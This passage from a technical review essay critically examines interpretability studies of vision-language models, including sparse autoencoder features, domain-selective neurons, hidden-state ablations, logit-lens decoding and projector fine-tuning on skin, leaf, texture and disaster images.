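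The feature names suggest that much of what a model needs for medical questions consists of finer features, but a general "medical" feature may exist as well. Every image in the study is a chest X-ray, and Renzulli and colleagues subtracted the average image vector before training, which removes anything that all the images share. Looking for a general medical feature would require training an autoencoder on several image domains together.

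The entropy method is likely to miss such finer features, since it favours patterns found in nearly every image of a domain. It could pass over a neuron for fluid around the lungs and select one for grey pictures with dark borders, even though the second neuron may have no effect on answers to questions about lungs.

### How a feature's name can mislead

Images that strongly activate a feature usually have several things in common. If most of them show a spider on its web, the feature might respond to the spider or to the web. To tell which, Bouanani, Berend and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Semantic Projection*, pair each activating image with a contrastive image that is similar according to a separate image model but activates the feature less than average. They then ask a vision-language model what appears in the activating images but not in the contrastive ones.

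The medical test uses WhyLesion-CLIP, a model for skin images, with an autoencoder trained on about 25,000 close-up photographs of skin lesions. It covers 64 of the autoencoder's features, with 16 activating and 16 contrastive images for each. The candidate names were eight diagnoses plus names proposed by GPT-5.2. To name a feature, the method subtracts from each activating image's vector part of what it shares with its contrastive partner, averages the results, and selects the name whose text vector best matches that average.

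One feature was active on extreme close-ups of nails. Several methods labeled it "trichoscopic close-up", after the photographic technique. The method that used contrastive images, which were taken with the same technique, labeled it "longitudinal nail streaks" instead. For another feature, it replaced "hair shafts present" with "dense scalp hairs". A neuron that responds to hair or to a photographic technique, rather than to disease, could easily look selective for medical images.

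Bouanani and colleagues checked the names with another skin model, not a dermatologist. They measured how well a feature's activation on new images correlated with that model's scores for how well the name fitted those images. The best version of their method had an average correlation of 0.25, compared with 0.23 for the best rival. The standard errors are about 0.02 each, so this test alone doesn't establish that their method is better. A correlation of 0.25 means that the scores account for only about 6% of the variation in activation.

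Contrastive images can also lead to worse names. A feature for elephants in everyday photographs was named "elephant tree" because its contrastive images showed other animals in the same habitat, and subtracting them removed most of what was animal-like. In the skin test, the two sets had an average similarity of 0.96, where 1 means identical. Subtracting everything shared by a pair this similar leaves a vector with only 28% of its original length, and subtracting half as much worked better.

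Even a correct name leaves open whether the feature influences the model's output, as *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) points out.

### Satellite, driving and document images

The most careful study of another domain is *Decomposing Earth Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (Benson, Yang and Reichstein, 2026), which uses satellite data. It examines AlphaEarth, a model that represents each ten-metre square of land with 64 numbers and does not answer questions. The study measured how informative the model's raw dimensions and the 1,024 features of a sparse autoencoder were about 20 groups of concepts, such as water and cropland. A typical raw dimension was informative about 12 of the groups, while 88% of the autoencoder's live features were informative about at most one.

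However, 80% of the features matched no group. Benson and colleagues also trained an autoencoder with a fixed random dictionary, so that only the encoder learned, and 89% of its features matched at most one group. The apparent specificity therefore came from sparsity, because a feature must be active on roughly 30% of a group's pixels to count as a match, and the average feature is active on only 1.6% of all pixels. Learning the dictionary mainly improved the reconstruction, reducing the unexplained variance from 22% to 2.7%. *MEDSAE* has no random-dictionary control, so its small drop in entropy could also come from sparsity.

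For driving, Gagvani, Namikas and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for End-to-End Self-Driving*, studied a model that plans a car's path from one camera. Groups of features recovered the intended route (left, right or straight) with 98.3% accuracy, but the planner receives the route as an input, so this is not very surprising. In a more useful test, they edited images to turn a green light red or to add a stop sign or pedestrians, and checked whether amplifying the features that responded to an edit changed braking in the expected direction. It did in 61% of cases, and the correlation between the two effects was weak (r = 0.17).

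A limited search found no comparable autoencoder study of document images. The closest work is on attention heads that help a model read text in pictures. *How Do Large Vision-Language Models See Text in Image?* (2025) argues that these heads are distinct from heads that copy words from a text prompt. *From Retrieval to Recognition* (2026) finds that the two groups overlap in Qwen2-VL and Qwen3-VL, and that training a model to read mostly changes the strength of existing heads. If neurons and features behave like these heads, much of what a model uses to read a scanned page may not be specific to documents.

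### Dependence on training data and dictionary size

A serious objection to these methods is that the features partly reflect the autoencoder's training data, not just the underlying model. *Decoding Dark Matter* (2024) warns that autoencoders can learn frequent features but miss rare ones from specialised domains. An autoencoder trained on a general mix of images might therefore have hundreds of features for street scenes and few for X-rays, even if the underlying model distinguishes many diseases. *SAE-V* (2025) describes an autoencoder that failed to find sparse features in the image-and-text model Chameleon-7B, probably because it was trained on too few image tokens.

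Dictionary size affects how finely the features divide a concept, so the number of "medical features" in a model depends on the dictionary. A small dictionary might have one feature for forest, while a larger one has several for different kinds of forest. Benson and colleagues found three features for woody vegetation that were mostly active in tropical, semi-arid and northern regions, respectively. These could represent types of vegetation or just parts of the world, since random regional divisions matched climate and vegetation maps about as well as the features did.

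Better training can answer part of this objection. Researchers can train a specialised autoencoder on the target domain, or train nested dictionaries, in which the first few features have to reconstruct the data on their own. According to *Driving the Wrong Way* (2026), nesting puts general features in the small subsets and more specific ones in the larger sets. In the satellite study, changing the dictionary from 512 to 2,048 features, or starting training from a different random seed, changed the explained variance by less than one percentage point. The reconstructions were therefore about equally good, but the dictionaries may still have learned different features.

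A feature can be useful without being unique. If removing its direction from the hidden state impairs answers about X-rays but not other answers, the model relies on something in that direction, whichever dictionary the feature came from. The entropy method also depends on its data and settings, so it has no advantage over autoencoders in this respect.

### Removing a feature and measuring accuracy

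None of the main experiments in the LLaVA-NeXT, chest X-ray, skin, satellite and driving studies measures task accuracy after removing a feature. Zhang and colleagues come closest, with an approximation for a single answer. To explain why LLaVA-NeXT wrongly answered "yes" to a question about a map, they estimated how setting each feature to zero would change how likely the model was to answer "yes" rather than "no".

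In *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Medical Image Representation Learning*, Wesp, Holland and colleagues (2026) recovered up to 87.8% of the full image representation's performance on medical tasks using only ten features. A small set of features can therefore contain most of the information needed for these tasks, but the other features might contain the same information.

A direct test on LLaVA-NeXT would subtract a feature's contribution from the hidden state and leave the rest unchanged. Replacing the hidden state with the autoencoder's reconstruction would add the reconstruction error, which could lower accuracy by itself. As a control, the test would also need to remove equally active features from other domains. Related features would have to be removed together, because a model that loses one of two nearly identical features for fluid around the lungs may still use the other.

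## Hidden states and the claim that domain information goes partly unused

Turning off the domain-selective neurons changed the last hidden states of both vision-language models considerably, but changed accuracy in most domains by only a few points. Huo and colleagues infer that the models do not take full advantage of domain-specific information, and that the representations inside their language models are "highly generalized".

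The inference depends on the unstated premise that the change in the hidden states is a loss of domain information that would have helped answer the questions. If the change is something else, the model could give the same answers while using all the domain information it has.

"Domain information" can also mean either which domain an image belongs to, such as aerial photography, or the information needed to answer a question in that domain, such as the number of roofs. The entropy method selects neurons by the first, but answering the test questions requires the second. A model could count roofs well without any internal label for aerial photographs, so ignoring such a label would not be a defect.

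### How far the last hidden states move

Huo and colleagues measure the change with a deviation:

d = ‖Hₙ − H_d‖ / ‖Hₙ‖

Hₙ stands for the last layer's hidden states in the intact model, H_d for the same states with the neurons turned off, and the double bars for length. A deviation of 0% means the hidden states did not change. If a vector keeps its length, a deviation of 50% means it has turned by about 29 degrees.

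The table gives the deviations in per cent. The random rows show the average result of switching off equal numbers of randomly chosen neurons in all modules.

| Model | Neurons off in | Common | Medical | Driving | Documents | Remote sensing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-NeXT 7B | Vision encoder | 17.19 | 30.98 | 35.74 | 46.75 | 49.90 |
| LLaVA-NeXT 7B | Projector | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
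| LLaVA-NeXT 7B | Language model | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.02 |
| LLaVA-NeXT 7B | All modules | 17.19 | 30.98 | 35.74 | 46.75 | 49.90 |
| LLaVA-NeXT 7B | Random | 8.41 | 18.90 | 16.04 | 21.81 | 32.76 |
| InstructBLIP | Vision encoder | 2.44 | 17.93 | 5.33 | 26.11 | 23.76 |
| InstructBLIP | Q-Former | 2.93 | 11.61 | 6.95 | 14.58 | 6.52 |
| InstructBLIP | Language model | 6.84 | 12.13 | 9.62 | 7.80 | 11.98 |
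| InstructBLIP | All modules | 8.00 | 24.84 | 12.77 | 29.04 | 26.58 |
| InstructBLIP | Random | 5.13 | 8.15 | 8.57 | 14.85 | 9.91 |

In LLaVA-NeXT, almost all of the change starts in the vision encoder. Intervening on the 2,120 remote-sensing neurons in its language model changed the hidden states by only 0.02%. InstructBLIP has a Vicuna of the same size, and intervening on 1,419 remote-sensing neurons there changed them by 11.98%, about 600 times as much. Huo and colleagues don't explain the difference. Either the neurons they selected in LLaVA-NeXT's language model do almost nothing, or the intervention or the measurement was faulty. In either case, these neurons would not be evidence that useful information goes unused.

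Turning off random neurons also changed the hidden states considerably. In LLaVA-NeXT, turning off the selective neurons in all modules caused a deviation only 1.5 to 2.2 times as large, so much of it may be what any comparable damage to the encoder would cause. Across domains, the random deviation also increases with the number of selective neurons in the encoder, so part of the high figure for remote sensing presumably comes from its large number of selective neurons.

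The remaining gap between selective and random neurons could also arise because a random draw can include the vision encoders' silent neurons, which have no effect when switched off. Random neurons with firing rates similar to those of the selective neurons would be a fairer control. Switching off InstructBLIP's medical neurons moved the hidden states three times as far as switching off random neurons did, which is the strongest evidence for the first half of the argument.

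The result also depends on which positions in the sequence the measurement covers, which the definition doesn't specify. The model computes the first word of its answer from the last layer's state at the final position alone. The last layer's states at the image positions can change by any amount without affecting the answer, because no later layer uses them. In LLaVA-NeXT, image positions make up nearly the whole sequence, so if Hₙ includes them, a deviation of 50% could come mostly from vectors that the model never uses.

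### A large change that leaves the answer alone

Even if the measurement covers only the final position, a large deviation in the hidden state can leave the answer unchanged. The model scores each word in its vocabulary by taking the dot product of the hidden state and a fixed vector for that word. Whether "yes" scores higher than "no" therefore depends only on the hidden state's component along the difference between their two vectors.

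Take a hidden state with two numbers, where the first is the lead of "yes" over "no" and the second has no bearing on either. The intact state is (1, 10), which has a length of about 10.05. If switching off some neurons changes it to (1, 5), the deviation is 5/10.05, or 50%, about the same as for remote sensing in LLaVA-NeXT. "Yes" still leads by 1. If the state changes to (−1, 10) instead, the deviation is only 20%, but the answer is now "no". (Vicuna rescales the vector before it computes the scores, which can alter the size of a lead but not which word is ahead.)

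In a hidden state of 4,096 numbers, far more directions allow changes of the first kind, which are sideways to the yes-or-no direction. A random direction in that space typically has a cosine of about 1/64 with any given direction, so a 50% change in a random direction would move the state along the yes-or-no direction by only about 0.8% of the state's length. Changes inside a trained model aren't random, so this calculation is not an estimate of what happened in LLaVA-NeXT, and a sideways change could also give a third word the highest score. Still, if most of the change were unrelated to the answer, we would expect a large deviation with steady accuracy.

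A better measure would be the change in the lead of the correct answer over its closest rival, which the same runs could supply.

### Redundancy, side effects and weak tests

One rival explanation is redundancy, since other neurons may carry the same information. Text models show a related effect called self-repair. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) reports that disabling one attention layer led another to increase its effect and make up for part of the loss. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) reports that such compensation is imperfect and noisy but can mask the loss of an important component.

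Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, offer a simple account of self-repair. They had four text models judge whether statements were true. In Llama-3-8B, a single neuron accounted for 53% of the model's preference for the correct verdict, and neurons in later layers opposed its effect. When the researchers weakened the main neuron's signal, the opposition shrank in proportion, so the preference for the correct verdict fell less than it would have if the opposition had stayed constant. Across the four models, 52 of 81 later units behaved this way, but the sample was not random because the researchers had picked units whose output favoured or suppressed words for truth and falsity.

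Their work also shows a problem with setting neurons to zero. Suppose a neuron has a value of 4 for true statements and 2 for false ones. A value of 3 would favour neither verdict, but zero is on the "false" side, three times as far from 3 as the neuron's normal value for false statements. Setting the neuron to zero therefore pushes the model towards "false" instead of just removing the information. In remote sensing, where many answers are "yes" or "no", this push could raise or lower accuracy whether or not the model uses the image. *Mechanisms of Object Localization in Vision-Language Models* (2026) uses a gentler method, replacing the image vectors that enter the language model with an average over many images.

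To distinguish redundancy from non-use, one would have to remove the information from every neuron that carries it. *Amnesic Probing* (2020) introduced a method for this. The experimenter trains a probe to read a property from the hidden states, removes the directions that make it readable, and lets the model continue from the altered states. For a single direction w of length one, the altered state is

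h̃ = h − (h · w)w

*Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025) breaks amnesic probing down into four checks. The model must contain the information, removing it must lower performance, the drop must be larger than when the same amount of random information is removed, and restoring the information should bring performance close to its original level.

To apply the method here, an experimenter could choose a property such as whether an aerial tile contains a road, and remove it from the image vectors as they enter the language model. If accuracy on questions about roads then fell further than in the random control, the model was using the information, and the small effects in *MMNeuron* would have to come from spare copies of it or a poor choice of neurons. If accuracy didn't fall, even though a probe had easily detected the property beforehand,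 that would be good evidence that the model doesn't use it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) notes that the method assumes a probe can detect the property and the removal is complete.

A second rival explanation is that the neurons changed the hidden states in ways unrelated to the domain. One test would be to measure accuracy after turning off random neurons or other domains' neurons. Another would be activation patching, which copies values from one run of the model into another. For example, one could run the model on two aerial tiles, one with three buildings and one with nine, and copy the remote-sensing neurons' values from the second run into the first. If the answer moved from three towards nine, the neurons would carry information that the model uses to count buildings. If it moved no more than after copying random neurons' values, the large deviation would be weak evidence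 that the neurons carry domain information.

The test may also have been too insensitive to detect a real loss, especially where the models scored only slightly above guessing. *Towards Interpreting Visual Information Processing in Vision-Language Models* (2024) uses a more sensitive design, testing only objects that the model identifies correctly and needs the image to identify. It replaces some of the image vectors with an average vector and counts how many identifications become wrong. Replacing the vectors at the object's location caused more errors than replacing a similar number chosen at random or by a gradient-based ranking. If removing the domain-selective neurons made no difference even on questions selected this way, an insensitive test would no longer be a good explanation.

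These rival explanations can all be true at once, and none shows that the models fully use domain information. Later experiments tested more directly for unused information by training models on specialised images and by probing models that had answered wrongly.

### Three stages in the language model

Huo and colleagues also propose an account of how the language model processes image features. They counted the selective neurons in each layer of Vicuna and found two clear turning points in both models, one in the middle layers and one near the output, so they divide the processing into three stages. In their account, the first layers align the projected image features with the space of word vectors, and by the first turning point the model needs more selective neurons to handle the domain information. The next layers generalise the features, and the number of selective neurons falls sharply.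 The last layers prepare the response, and the number rises again, which they attribute to neurons specific to the target tasks.

If this account is correct, domain information goes unused because the middle layers turn it into something more general before the model answers. But the evidence for the stages is indirect.

The idea comes from research on languages. In *How do Large Language Models Handle Multilingualism?*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2024) proposed that a text model understands a question by converting it into English-like representations, then solves the task, then generates an answer in the original language. They tested these stages by switching off language-specific neurons in one part of the model at a time. When they switched off those in the understanding layers, performance on a reading task fell by 14% in languages other than English but stayed stable in English.

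Their neurons also had far larger effects than those in *MMNeuron*. In Vicuna-7B, switching off about 0.13% of the neurons reduced the average score for summaries in four languages from 26.6 to 0.37, while switching off the same number of random neurons left it at 26.7. They ranked neurons by how much each one changed its layer's output, rather than by how often it fired, and they included neurons in attention.

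Huo and colleagues proposed the three stages after finding fewer domain-specific neurons in the feed-forward layers in the middle of the model, and they didn't examine attention. In the earlier language study, the number of language-specific neurons dropped in the middle layers only within attention and stayed about level in the feed-forward layers. Images may differ from languages here, but the language result doesn't support a general three-stage pattern in feed-forward neurons. Differences in firing rates between layers could also affect the counts, as they could in the vision encoder.

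A further difficulty with the third stage is that Huo and colleagues selected the neurons while the model processed an image and a question, without generating an answer. Nearly all of LLaVA-NeXT's positions belong to the image, so a rise in selective neurons near the output mostly reflects image positions, where the model isn't preparing a response.

### Reading the layers with the logit lens

To support the three stages, Huo and colleagues used the logit lens, a method for translating hidden states from the middle of a model into words. Each layer adds its output to the hidden state, so the final state is the state at layer l plus everything that later layers add. The logit lens leaves out those additions and treats the intermediate state as if it were the final one:

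LogitLens(hₗ) = Norm(hₗ)W_U

Norm is the model's usual rescaling step, and W_U is the unembedding matrix, which contains the vectors used to score each word in the vocabulary. A final step converts the scores into probabilities.

*Do Llamas Work in English?* (Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues, 2024) applied the logit lens to Llama-2 while the model translated the French word "fleur" into Chinese. The last layer gave the correct Chinese character, but middle layers gave the English word "flower". Across many such prompts, the early layers produced no sensible words, the middle layers favoured the English version of the answer, and the last few switched to the target language.

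Huo and colleagues gave InstructBLIP an aerial image of New York and applied the lens to the second image position. "Hermann" and "Baltimore" were among the top candidates in some layers, which they take as a sign that the lens partly reflects concepts the model has understood. Baltimore is a city in the same part of the United States, but they display the top five candidates for each layer, about 160 words for a single position, and one of these could easily relate to a city by chance. Also, that position in InstructBLIP holds a Q-Former vector, which depends partly on the question, rather than the second patch of the photograph. Counting how often place names appear for aerial images, X-rays and letters would show whether the example is typical.

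The more systematic evidence is the entropy of the decoded probabilities, which is high when many words are about equally likely. In both smaller models, the average entropy starts high, falls steeply in the middle layers and rises slightly at the end. Huo and colleagues match these phases to their three stages. They report four layers for the 13B model:

| Position | Layer 0 | Layer 11 | Layer 28 | Layer 40 |
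|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image | 8.27 | 8.38 | 3.34 | 3.62 |
| Text | 8.18 | 8.47 | 2.44 | 2.27 |

If the values use natural logarithms, the first entropy value at image positions corresponds to about 3,900 equally likely words, and the value at layer 28 to about 28 words. The steep fall is clear in the larger model too. The final rise is not clear, because it occurs only at image positions, while entropy at text positions falls slightly. If the rise came from choosing the words of the response, it should appear at text positions, where the answer begins.

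Huo and colleagues also observe that image positions tend to have higher entropy than text positions, although the order is reversed at layer 11 of the 13B model. They suggest that an image vector is a sparse mixture of concepts instead of a single word. Another possible reason for the higher entropy is that image positions have no correct next word. Krojer, Nayak and colleagues (2026), in *LatentLens*, describe a training objective for such models that counts only errors in the target text. If training never rewards a prediction after an image patch, there is little reason to expect a confident one. In the New York example, the most likely token after the second image position was an end-of-text marker, with a probability below 40% even in the last layer.

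The shape of the curves isn't specific to images either. Wendler and colleagues found a similar plateau, fall and slight rebound in text-only Llama-2, and *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?* (2025) describes processing in three general phases as the main current theory of how language models work. The curves are compatible with the account of image domains, but they would probably look much the same without domain-selective neurons.

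High entropy in the early layers is the main evidence for an alignment stage, but it could also mean that the logit lens doesn't work there. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) describes the logit lens as unreliable, because a model may represent the same feature differently in different layers. The lens can also mislead in late layers. In *When Language Overwrites Vision* (2026), image patches decoded to commas and articles, but to words such as "bench" and "refrigerator" once the experimenters removed a component common to text.

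Krojer and colleagues tested how much the choice of lens matters. Their method compares an image vector with the vectors a language model produces for words in context, taken from almost three million captions. They used GPT-5 to judge whether any of the five closest words fitted the image. Averaged over 15 vision-language models and all layers, 68% of image vectors had a fitting word, compared with 24% under the logit lens. In the nine models they trained themselves, most image vectors already had a fitting word at the input layer, and these input vectors were often closest to word vectors from the language model's middle layers. The share was lower for LLaVA-NeXT-34B and Qwen2.5-VL-32B, at 33% to 35%.

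Feucht, Krojer and colleagues (2026) reached a similar conclusion with a different method in *Using OCR Heads to Verbalize Image Semantics*. They combined the weights of attention heads that help a model read text in pictures, and used the result as a lens that could decode sensible words for objects from the language model's first layer. Editing the same part of the hidden state also changed the output, for example making Qwen3-VL-2B describe an ant as an iPod.

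These results make it doubtful that the first layers need to align image features with language, though neither study tested the two smaller models in *MMNeuron*. A model also doesn't necessarily use a vector just because it is readable, and Krojer and colleagues acknowledge that they did not study how their descriptions relate to a model's behaviour.

Huo and colleagues acknowledge that the logit lens supports their account only indirectly, and that little is known about how the decoded concepts are encoded or how image features interact with words. They also say it is still unclear how the model passes on and ignores domain information between layers, and that their findings may not apply to models that feed visual information into the language model at several layers.

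A more direct test of the stages would be to switch off a domain's selective neurons in the early, middle and late layers separately, with random neurons from the same layers switched off as a control. If the account is right, removing the early neurons should damage the content of answers about that domain, while removing the late ones should mainly affect their wording.

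## Fine-tuning on skin, leaf, texture and disaster images

If a vision-language model receives domain information that it doesn't use, more training should be able to improve its answers without changing the vision encoder. In *Cross-Modal Projection in Multimodal LLMs Doesn't Really Project Visual Attributes*, Verma, Choi and colleagues (2024) tried this with LLaVA-1.5. They kept the CLIP encoder frozen and trained either the projector alone (about 20 million parameters) or the projector together with the 7-billion-parameter language model, to find out which part had acquired the new ability.

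Fine-tuning used four sets of labelled images: 19,561 photographs of skin diseases in 23 classes, 2,598 pictures of leaf diseases in 17 classes, 5,640 images of textures in 47 classes (such as "polka-dotted" and "honeycombed"), and 10,461 social-media photographs of disasters in four humanitarian categories. The prompt listed the classes in random order, and the model had to answer with one of them. Training made one pass through each set.

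The scores are macro-averaged F1. For each class, precision P is the share of images given that label that belong to the class, and recall R is the share of the class's images that get the label. The class's F1 score is 2PR/(P + R), which has a maximum of 1. The reported score is the mean over all classes, so a rare disease counts as much as a common one.

### Reading the projector's output with a probe

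Verma and colleagues also trained a probe to predict the class from the projector's output. The probe averages the vectors of all image positions and passes the result through a small network. They trained a separate probe for each version of the model, using the same design and training images.

| | Skin | Leaf | Texture | Disaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 0.045 | 0.031 | 0.021 | 0.243 |
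| CLIP alone, untuned | 0.178 | 0.417 | 0.458 | 0.414 |
| LLaVA, untuned | 0.066 | 0.106 | 0.188 | 0.517 |
| LLaVA, projector trained | 0.293 | 0.222 | 0.451 | 0.623 |
| LLaVA, fully trained | 0.495 | 0.598 | 0.745 | 0.795 |
| Probe, untuned projector | 0.311 | 0.570 | 0.640 | 0.750 |
| Probe, after projector-only training | 0.218 | 0.413 | 0.474 | 0.603 |
| Probe, after full training | 0.253 | 0.535 | 0.621 | 0.724 |
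| Classifier trained on CLIP's image vectors | 0.605 | 0.699 | 0.764 | 0.751 |

On skin diseases, untuned LLaVA did little better than guessing. CLIP alone, which picks the label whose text vector best matches the image, scored almost three times as high, and the probe scored higher than CLIP. Training only the projector raised LLaVA's score from 0.066 to 0.293 and lowered the probe's from 0.311 to 0.218. Training the whole model instead gave 0.495 for LLaVA and 0.253 for the probe. The results for leaves and textures follow the same pattern. On disaster images, the closest of the four to ordinary web photographs, untuned LLaVA beat CLIP, but training again raised LLaVA's score and lowered the probe's.

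Verma and colleagues conclude that untuned LLaVA does not use some of the domain information available to it. They also conclude that the language model, rather than the projector, identifies domain attributes after fine-tuning, because the answers improve while the probe recovers less domain information from the projector's output.

### Whether untuned LLaVA leaves information idle

The gap between the probe and untuned LLaVA is weak evidence on its own, because the probe learned from labelled examples and LLaVA had not. In the last row of the table, a classifier trained on CLIP's image vectors scored 0.605 on skin diseases, while CLIP without that training scored 0.178. This difference of 0.427 is larger than the gap of 0.245 between the probe and untuned LLaVA. A classifier also learns from labels where the annotators drew the line between two classes, which is information an untuned model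 lacks.

Untuned CLIP is a fairer comparison, and it beat LLaVA on three of the four sets. But CLIP scores every label and takes the best, while LLaVA has to generate a name after reading a list of up to 47 labels. In *Why are Visually-Grounded Language Models Bad at Image Classification?*, Zhang, Unell and colleagues (2024) varied the length of the list for LLaVA-1.5. With 100 classes from ImageNet, a large collection of object photographs, LLaVA chose correctly 46.6% of the time and CLIP 92.7%. With two classes, LLaVA reached 94.3% and CLIP 99.8%. The disaster set has only four categories, which may be one reason untuned LLaVA did well on it.

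LLaVA's accuracy also depends on how researchers obtain its answer. When it wrote freely about photographs of cars, it named the right car model 0% of the time. When Zhang and colleagues instead compared the probabilities it gave to the possible names, and corrected for how probable each name was without the image, accuracy rose to 48.8%, compared with 77.5% for CLIP on the same kind of photograph. So some of the information that seems unused did affect LLaVA's probabilities, but too weakly to determine which words it wrote.

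Neither factor accounts for the whole gap. With only two flower classes to choose from, LLaVA scored 67.1% and CLIP 96.9%. *African or European Swallow?* (2024) gave several vision-language models and their CLIP encoders the same four options and found the vision-language models consistently less accurate, though the gap varied greatly between kinds of object. The two smaller models in *MMNeuron*, LLaVA-NeXT and InstructBLIP, also show the gap. With all 102 flower names in the prompt, they scored 8.5% and 26.8%, while their vision encoders scored 76.0% and 81.0% in the tests by Zhang and colleagues.

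The best evidence for idle information comes from a linear classifier that Zhang and colleagues trained on the last layer of LLaVA-1.5. Given only the hidden state at the final position of the prompt, it identified 94.5% of new flower photographs, while LLaVA itself named 5.9%. That position holds a colon, not a piece of the photograph, so the language model's attention layers must have moved information about the flower there. This classifier also learned from labels, but labels could not have helped it recognise new flowers if the hidden state contained nothing about them. (*Encoded but Unused* (2026) follows visual evidence through the language model layer by layer.)

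The same gap appears in simple drawings. According to *Vision language models are blind* (2024), vision-language models often fail at tasks such as counting the intersections in a line chart, yet probes on two small models could count them with at least 99.47% accuracy, both before and after the projector.

Zhang and colleagues trace the problem to the data used to connect images with text. LLaVA-1.5 correctly classified 82.7% of images from ImageNet classes whose names occurred more than 10,000 times in its training data, but only 3.0% of images from classes whose names occurred fewer than ten times. CLIP's accuracy showed no such relation to these counts, and the relation in LLaVA disappeared after training on ImageNet, which suggests that the rare classes are not simply harder to see. CLIP seems able to distinguish many things that LLaVA has rarely been trained to name. These probably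 include skin and leaf diseases, though Zhang and colleagues did not count how often their names occur.

### Why the probe's score can fall while the answers improve

The second conclusion relies on the probe to measure what the projector's output contains, and the probe measures this poorly. Fully trained LLaVA outscored the probe on all four sets, with 0.495 against the probe's 0.253 on skin diseases. The language model receives the image only through the projector's vectors, so those vectors must contain enough information for a score of at least 0.495.

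The averaging step is a likely reason. LLaVA-1.5 divides an image into 576 patches, so a lesion that covers six of them gets only about 1% of the weight in the average. Attention can give those patches much more. Averaging also hides patterns. If a feature is +1 on half of the patches and −1 on the other half, its average is zero, the same as if it were zero everywhere.

After full training, the probe's scores on leaves, textures and disasters fell by 3% to 6% of their original values. Verma and colleagues report the spread between runs for LLaVA's scores but not for the probe's, so it's hard to tell whether drops this small are real. The drops after projector-only training, 20% to 30% on every set, are much less likely to be noise.

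Even a real drop might mean only that the vectors are rearranged in a way that suits this probe less well. In *Lost in Embeddings*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2025) compared each image's nearest neighbours before and after the projector, using photographs of 200 bird species. In LLaVA, 40% of the neighbours stayed the same, and the share of photographs with at least one of the same species among their five nearest neighbours fell from 21.8% to 17.2%. In Qwen2.5-VL, only 8% of the neighbours stayed the same, but that share rose from 11.7% to 26.4%. A projector can therefore change almost all of the nearest neighbours and still make species easier to recognise.

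The projector may also discard some information to make the rest easier for the language model to use. Suppose its output has two numbers, and the frozen language model uses only the first to name diseases. Before training, the average output is (0.1, 4) for acne and (−0.1, −4) for eczema, and each number varies from image to image with a standard deviation of 1. A good probe would use the second number and be right almost every time, while the language model would be right 54% of the time. If training changes the averages to (1.5, 0.5) and (−1.5, −0.5), the language model's accuracy rises to 93%, but the output contains less information about the disease, so even the best possible probe falls to 94%.

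### How much the projector can learn by itself

Verma and colleagues found that training only the projector fell far short of full training. On leaf diseases, it brought LLaVA to 0.222, well below the 0.417 that CLIP reached without any training. This might suggest that the projector can do little for a new domain.

Zhang and colleagues got a very different result with the same model. When they trained only the projector, LLaVA-1.5 scored 97.6% on flowers and 90.4% on cars. When they also trained the language model using LoRA adapters, which are small added matrices, it scored 97.9% and 90.7%. On ImageNet, training only the projector gave 85.7%, about the same as a linear classifier on CLIP's features (85.2%).

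The most obvious difference is the amount of training. Zhang and colleagues went through the 2,000 flower images 50 times in batches of 64, or about 1,560 weight updates. Verma and colleagues went through the leaf images once with LLaVA-1.5's default settings. If they used the usual fine-tuning batch size of 128, the projector received about 20 updates. The projector-only scores in the table may therefore reflect too little training rather than the limit of what a projector can learn.

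Flowers and cars could also be easier than skin diseases, so the result may not carry over to medicine. Zhang and colleagues did not train a probe on the projector's output either, so their results don't show whether longer training would raise or lower that probe's score. All of these fine-tuning results come from LLaVA, which has a small feed-forward projector, except for similar results that Zhang and colleagues report for BLIP-2, which preceded InstructBLIP and uses a Q-Former. Verma and colleagues list the Q-Former among the designs they did not test.

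### Underuse before training and recognition afterwards

The claim that the language model underuses domain information is compatible with the claim that it is the part that models domain attributes, because the first describes the model before fine-tuning and the second mainly describes it afterward. Before fine-tuning, the projector's output contains information about the disease, and some of it probably reaches the last layer, as it does for flowers, but few of the language model's weights connect that information with the right name. Fine-tuning can add this connection by changing the language model, or it can change the projector so that its output takes a form the language model already connects with the name.

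Projector-only training leaves the language model's weights unchanged, so everything the system learns from it is in the projector. Verma and colleagues recognise this, and suggest that the updated projector makes better use of knowledge the frozen language model already had. Here the language model "models" the attributes only in the sense that it turns the projector's vectors into the name of a disease. The title of their paper overstates the evidence, since the projector has to send different vectors for acne and eczema for the language model to name them correctly.

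Full training changes the language model and the projector together, and the probe can't separate their contributions. A more direct test would be to pair each trained part with the original version of the other and compare the scores. If the trained language model kept most of the gain with the original projector, most of the new ability would be in the language model. If neither combination worked, the two parts would have adapted to each other.

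The results support Huo and colleagues' suspicion that such models use domain information only partly, although the results come from other tasks and do not depend on domain-selective neurons. Skin diseases are the only overlap with the specialised domains in *MMNeuron*, which tested medical images using questions about figures from biomedical papers. Those figures were not limited to photographs of skin.

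### Projector studies from 2026

Iskandar, Selvan and Victoroff (2026) ran half of the proposed swap test in *Projector Is All You Train*, using 3D objects instead of photographs. They connected an encoder for point clouds (sets of coloured points in space) to three language models, and trained either the projector alone or the projector and LoRA adapters together. Each run had 16 hours on one GPU. The table gives classification accuracy in per cent, averaged over two prompts, first for projector-only training and then for joint training.

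| Language model | ModelNet40 | Objaverse | OmniObject3D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 62.8 / 53.5 | 64.0 / 63.2 | 44.9 / 39.8 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 59.6 / 58.9 | 60.9 / 69.9 | 40.7 / 47.7 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 61.0 / 55.7 | 70.9 / 70.7 | 43.5 / 48.1 |

Projector-only training matched or beat PointLLM, an earlier model for 3D objects, in nearly every comparison. It is less clear whether it is as good as joint training. It led on ModelNet40 with all three language models, but joint training led by 4.5 to 9 points in three of the other six comparisons. Each setting was run once, and scores could change a lot during training. With Llama, projector-only accuracy on Objaverse fell from 70.1% after 12 hours to 64.0% after 16. Projector-only training is also about twice as fast, so the projector-only models had seen roughly twice as many examples.

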